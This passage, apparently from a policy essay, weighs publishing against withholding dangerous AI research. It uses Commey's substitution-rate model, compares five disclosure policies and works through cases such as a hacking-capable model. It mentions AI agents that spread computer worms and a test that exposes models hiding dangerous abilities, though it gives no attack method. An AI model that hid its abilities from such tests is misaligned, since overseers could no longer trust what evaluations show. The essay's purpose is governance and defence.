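Commey separates three groups in discussing the fourth premise. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, may steal a withheld model or build their own. Opportunistic attackers mostly have to wait for someone to publish one. Many defenders, such as small organisations and volunteer software maintainers, also have no other way to get one.

In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each obtain a substitute at a constant rate. If a group's rate is λ per year, the probability that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If an advance would be equally useful to every group, this probability also measures how much publication adds to the group's expected ability by then.

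Commey's illustrative rates for obtaining an advance without publication are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At the one-year mark, publishing would have given the sophisticated attackers 39 per cent of the advance's full value and the defenders 50 per cent, because they would have obtained the rest anyway. An opportunist with no other route to the advance would gain 100 per cent.

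Withholding would therefore delay defenders more than the most capable attackers, and opportunists most of all. It could still be worthwhile if opportunists would do much of the harm, or if the advance is much more useful for attack than for defence. The percentages aren't forecasts, because Commey chose the rates for illustration, but they show that a developer should say which attackers it hopes to delay.

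### Withholding needs agreed rules too

Even if withholding research lowers the risk, somebody has to decide what to withhold. Whittlestone and Ovadya list five questions for the AI field: what forms of release exist, when to use each, what process should govern the decision, who should take part, and who should manage and pay for it all. A researcher ordered not to publish will want to know what the restriction covers, who decided on it, how long it lasts and how to appeal.

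Frontier AI has no agreed answer to any of these questions. The December findings have no publication date, and an outsider can hardly appeal a decision without knowing which algorithm it concerns.

The lack of consensus also weakens the case for restricting publication. If experts can't agree on how dangerous a model must be before its release is unacceptable, they can't agree on when secrecy is justified, because both judgments depend on the same limit. The biosecurity board had this problem when it split 12 to 6 over a single paper.

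Supporters of withholding can reply that a developer needs nobody's permission to keep its own result private for three months, and that it can reverse this decision but can't undo publication. A government that forbids other people to publish needs a much better justification. So the lack of agreed rules is a serious objection to compulsory, broad or permanent restrictions, but a fairly minor one to a short delay that a developer chooses for itself.

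### Would secrecy prolong the gap?

The lack of standards can also be a reason for developers to publish more. In the forum post on AI standards, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung point out that American safety standards often begin with industry experts informally converging on practices that work, which a standards body later writes down. They urge safety researchers to share their practices across organisations and then publish them in concrete form.

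If developers respond to the lack of standards by publishing less, standards committees will have fewer methods, test results and failures to learn from. The standards will then take longer to write, giving developers a reason to keep withholding their work. A rule requiring developers to withhold research until standards exist could therefore prevent those standards from ever being written.

Secrecy can also damage a standard that already exists. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) cites Dual_EC_DRBG, a method in a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced the standard, and NIST later withdrew the method. Two Microsoft researchers had warned publicly in 2007 that whoever chose the method's constants might be able to predict its output. They could spot this risk because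 NIST had published the specification, but their warning had little effect for years.

The case for publishing every advance also has limits. Standards committees need evidence about how models behave and which tests work, but they seldom need a working attack. A developer could withhold an attack and still publish the kind of search record that the cryptographers' review panel asked for in November, provided the record didn't lead readers to the attack.

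### Publishing the evidence without the recipe

Researchers can publish part of their work and withhold the rest. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), for example, measures how public posts can affect which sources AI search tools cite. The researchers published the measurements because companies already sell this kind of manipulation, and defenders need the figures to decide what to fix first. They withheld the templates for generating the content and other tools that would make manipulation easier.

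*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) was published more cautiously. The researchers reviewed the work before publication and informed the Canadian government. They planned to release their test environment and describe how they had contained the worm, but kept the source code, the agents' configurations and the experimental data within the research team. Another laboratory could use the environment to test its own models, which is roughly what a standards committee would need, but it would be hard to check how well the original worm performed without the code and data.

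Outsiders could check more if they could use sensitive material without taking a copy. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes this kind of access for AI systems that do dangerous research. Trusted institutions would use these systems only through a monitored cloud service that checks identities and keeps detailed records of use. Members of a standards committee could examine a withheld test in much the same way.

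Separating evidence from instructions is hardest in mathematics, because a proof that an attack works may also explain how to carry it out. The developer could still demonstrate the attack by recovering a secret key that outsiders had chosen, but only if the attack were practical to run.

So this reply is convincing for most tests of models but less convincing for attacks on ciphers. It also depends on developers withholding only what is dangerous. A company that redacts evidence because publishing it would help a rival, as Anthropic did with METR's findings, leaves the committee with just as little information.

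### Five policies

A developer or government could respond to the missing standards in at least five ways. Five criteria help compare them: how much the policy slows attackers, how much it hinders defenders and researchers, what people must agree on first, who decides and hears appeals, and how much evidence it leaves for future standards.

Serious researchers have defended publishing everything. Shevlane and Dafoe write that Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first argued that models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous. When his team published its own language model in full, he accepted that such models carried dangers but argued that researchers needed access to them to guard against misuse. Rowan Zellers made a similar case for Grover, though his team was initially cautious with its largest versions. Publishing everything requires no agreement on what is dangerous and gives committees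 the most material to work with, but it also gives opportunistic attackers everything at once.

Deciding case by case is closer to what most developers do. Google said in 2019 that it generally shared its research but first reviewed each piece for possible abuse. It considered the size of the benefits and harms, how unusual the work was and how people might reduce the danger. A careful reviewer can tailor the decision to each advance. But the company judges its own work, and many researchers take few precautions when the choice is theirs, as *Recognition Without Mitigation* found for papers on AI hacking agents.

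A third policy requires outside review only in named areas. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) suggests that institutional review boards could assess, before publication, how a new security model might spread. Researchers would not publish a model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, and would test it only in isolation. People can agree more easily that a paper is about autonomous hacking than that it is too dangerous, so a list of areas needs less consensus than a danger threshold. The main weakness is that an unlisted advance in general reasoning might improve hacking more than any paper in a listed area.

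Delay with a fixed deadline comes from computer security. Castro and Goldwasser both support responsible disclosure, which for software usually involves a deadline. Commey's formula can help to set one. Suppose selected defenders receive an advance early and install protection at a rate of μ per year, sophisticated attackers obtain substitutes at a rate of λ, and the developer publishes after τ years. The probability that a typical defender is ready before both the attackers and the deadline is:

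μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year delay succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and an endless delay would do hardly any better. Under Commey's main rates, defenders take about five months and attackers about a year, and a one-year delay succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The right deadline therefore depends on how fast people can install a defence, and sometimes no deadline will help much.

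Government control is the strictest of the five, and it can bind a developer that would otherwise keep publishing while others held back. Sam Altman and Brad Smith support versions of it in the case of breaking encryption. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that on the same day Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on AI, although a company can want such limits without wanting officials to approve its papers.

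The government already exercises some of this power in private. VandeHei's column on the NSA, which interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei approves of the NSA's involvement but doesn't know why officials keep it quiet. Other developers can't learn from rejections that are kept secret.

The reported plan to require security clearances would go further. According to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and AI companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or limit key research to American staff. Officials can also make technical mistakes that only outsiders catch. Castro recalls the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption plan under which the government would have held the keys. The computer scientist Matt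 Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan.

| Policy | Effect on attackers | Cost to defenders and researchers | What people must agree on first | Who decides, and who hears appeals | Evidence for future standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | No delay; opportunists gain most | None from secrecy | Nothing | Nobody needs to decide | The most, including dangerous detail |
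| Decide case by case | Varies, and one mistaken developer can undo the others' restraint | Varies | Nothing | Each developer; usually no appeal | Uneven, because developers choose what to show |
| Review named areas | Delays those who rely on publication in those areas | A wait for a minority of papers | The areas and the reviewers | A board, with appeal to a second panel | Good if the board publishes its reasons |
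| Delay with a fixed deadline | Delays them until the deadline at most | Temporary | The length of the delay and any exceptions | The developer at first, then the deadline; a neutral body could hear requests for more time | Good, but late |
| Government control | Potentially the longest delay, but weak against foreign developers | High, especially for foreign staff and small firms | Legal powers and their limits | Officials, with appeal to courts if the law allows it | Poor if officials keep tests and reasons secret |

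In Commey's own comparison, which covers only model weights, no policy always wins either. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with removable safeguards came first in 44 per cent, early access for defenders followed by release in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares aren't probabilities, and the share for controlled access varied from 8 to 32 per cent when Commey changed the range of assumptions.

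Review of named areas and a fixed deadline work better together than either does alone. Limiting review to named areas exempts most research, and the deadline stops a cautious board from postponing a decision forever. People can agree on which areas to list and how many months to allow without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. The board would need the power to extend a deadline when no defence was ready, and it should have to explain each extension publicly. Government control makes most sense as a fallback for the few advances where one developer's mistake could be catastrophic, under published rules and with a right of appeal.

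### A cheaper training method

A developer might find a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power. The method would have many good uses and be no more useful for hacking than for medicine, so no sensible list of dangerous areas would include it.

Suppose a new method cuts the cost of a frontier model from $100 million to $10 million. The attackers who gain most are those who can afford $10 million but not $100 million. Withholding the method would be justified only if such groups exist, have the skill to use it, and want a model more dangerous than any they could download. Rivals would also have to be unlikely to find the method soon, and somebody would have to use the delay to prepare. These conditions will seldom all be met, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The developer also has an unusually strong commercial motive for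 keeping such a method secret, so outsiders should expect good evidence before they accept a safety reason.

Existing rules give the developer a reason to disclose at least that the method exists. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model that used to take 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train would now take 5 × 10²⁵, so it could fall outside the law even though its abilities were unchanged. Regulators can't correct an outdated threshold if they don't know it is outdated, so the developer should tell them even if it keeps the method itself a trade secret.

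### A model with strong hacking ability

If a model could break into well-defended company networks, which no downloadable model can do, its developer could withhold the weights and still sell access. The second premise is therefore strongest in this case. A standard for customer checks and monitoring would restrain criminals as well as careless users.

Withholding the weights would be justified if the model were clearly better at hacking than anything attackers could soon obtain, and if the delay gave defenders a real chance to prepare. Suppose attackers will obtain a comparable model in six months on average, and the developer plans to publish the weights after six months. If an organisation with early access takes three months on average to protect itself, Commey's formula gives it a 63 per cent chance of being ready in time. If it takes a year on average, the chance falls to 26 per cent.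 The developer would do better to help slow organisations install security fixes than to extend the delay, because attackers would probably have a comparable model before the longer delay ended.

Withholding access as well as the weights is justified only if the safeguards are also too weak to keep criminals from using the model through the developer's own service. Even then, selected defenders should have access. There would be little reason to keep the weights private once anyone could download a model equally good at hacking.

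### A better safety test

Finally, a developer might have a test, made up of a method and 1,000 questions, that reliably reveals when a model is hiding dangerous abilities. Other developers would need the test, and a committee could base a standard on it, so withholding it would prolong the lack of standards that is supposed to justify withholding it.

Publishing everything could still ruin the test. Developers might train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and some questions might show an attacker which dangerous knowledge to look for. But the test's developer could publish the method, the error rates and 200 harmless sample questions, and give the other 800 to a neutral custodian that tests models for anyone who asks.

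Withholding the test's method too would be justified only if knowing the method were enough to defeat the test, or if the method also served as a practical guide to extracting dangerous knowledge from a model. The developer would have to demonstrate this to outside experts, since a test that nobody else may examine can't become a standard. Even then, the developer should report how often the test fails and set a date for reviewing the decision. The custodian could publish harmless questions as it retired them, so that researchers could check the old results.
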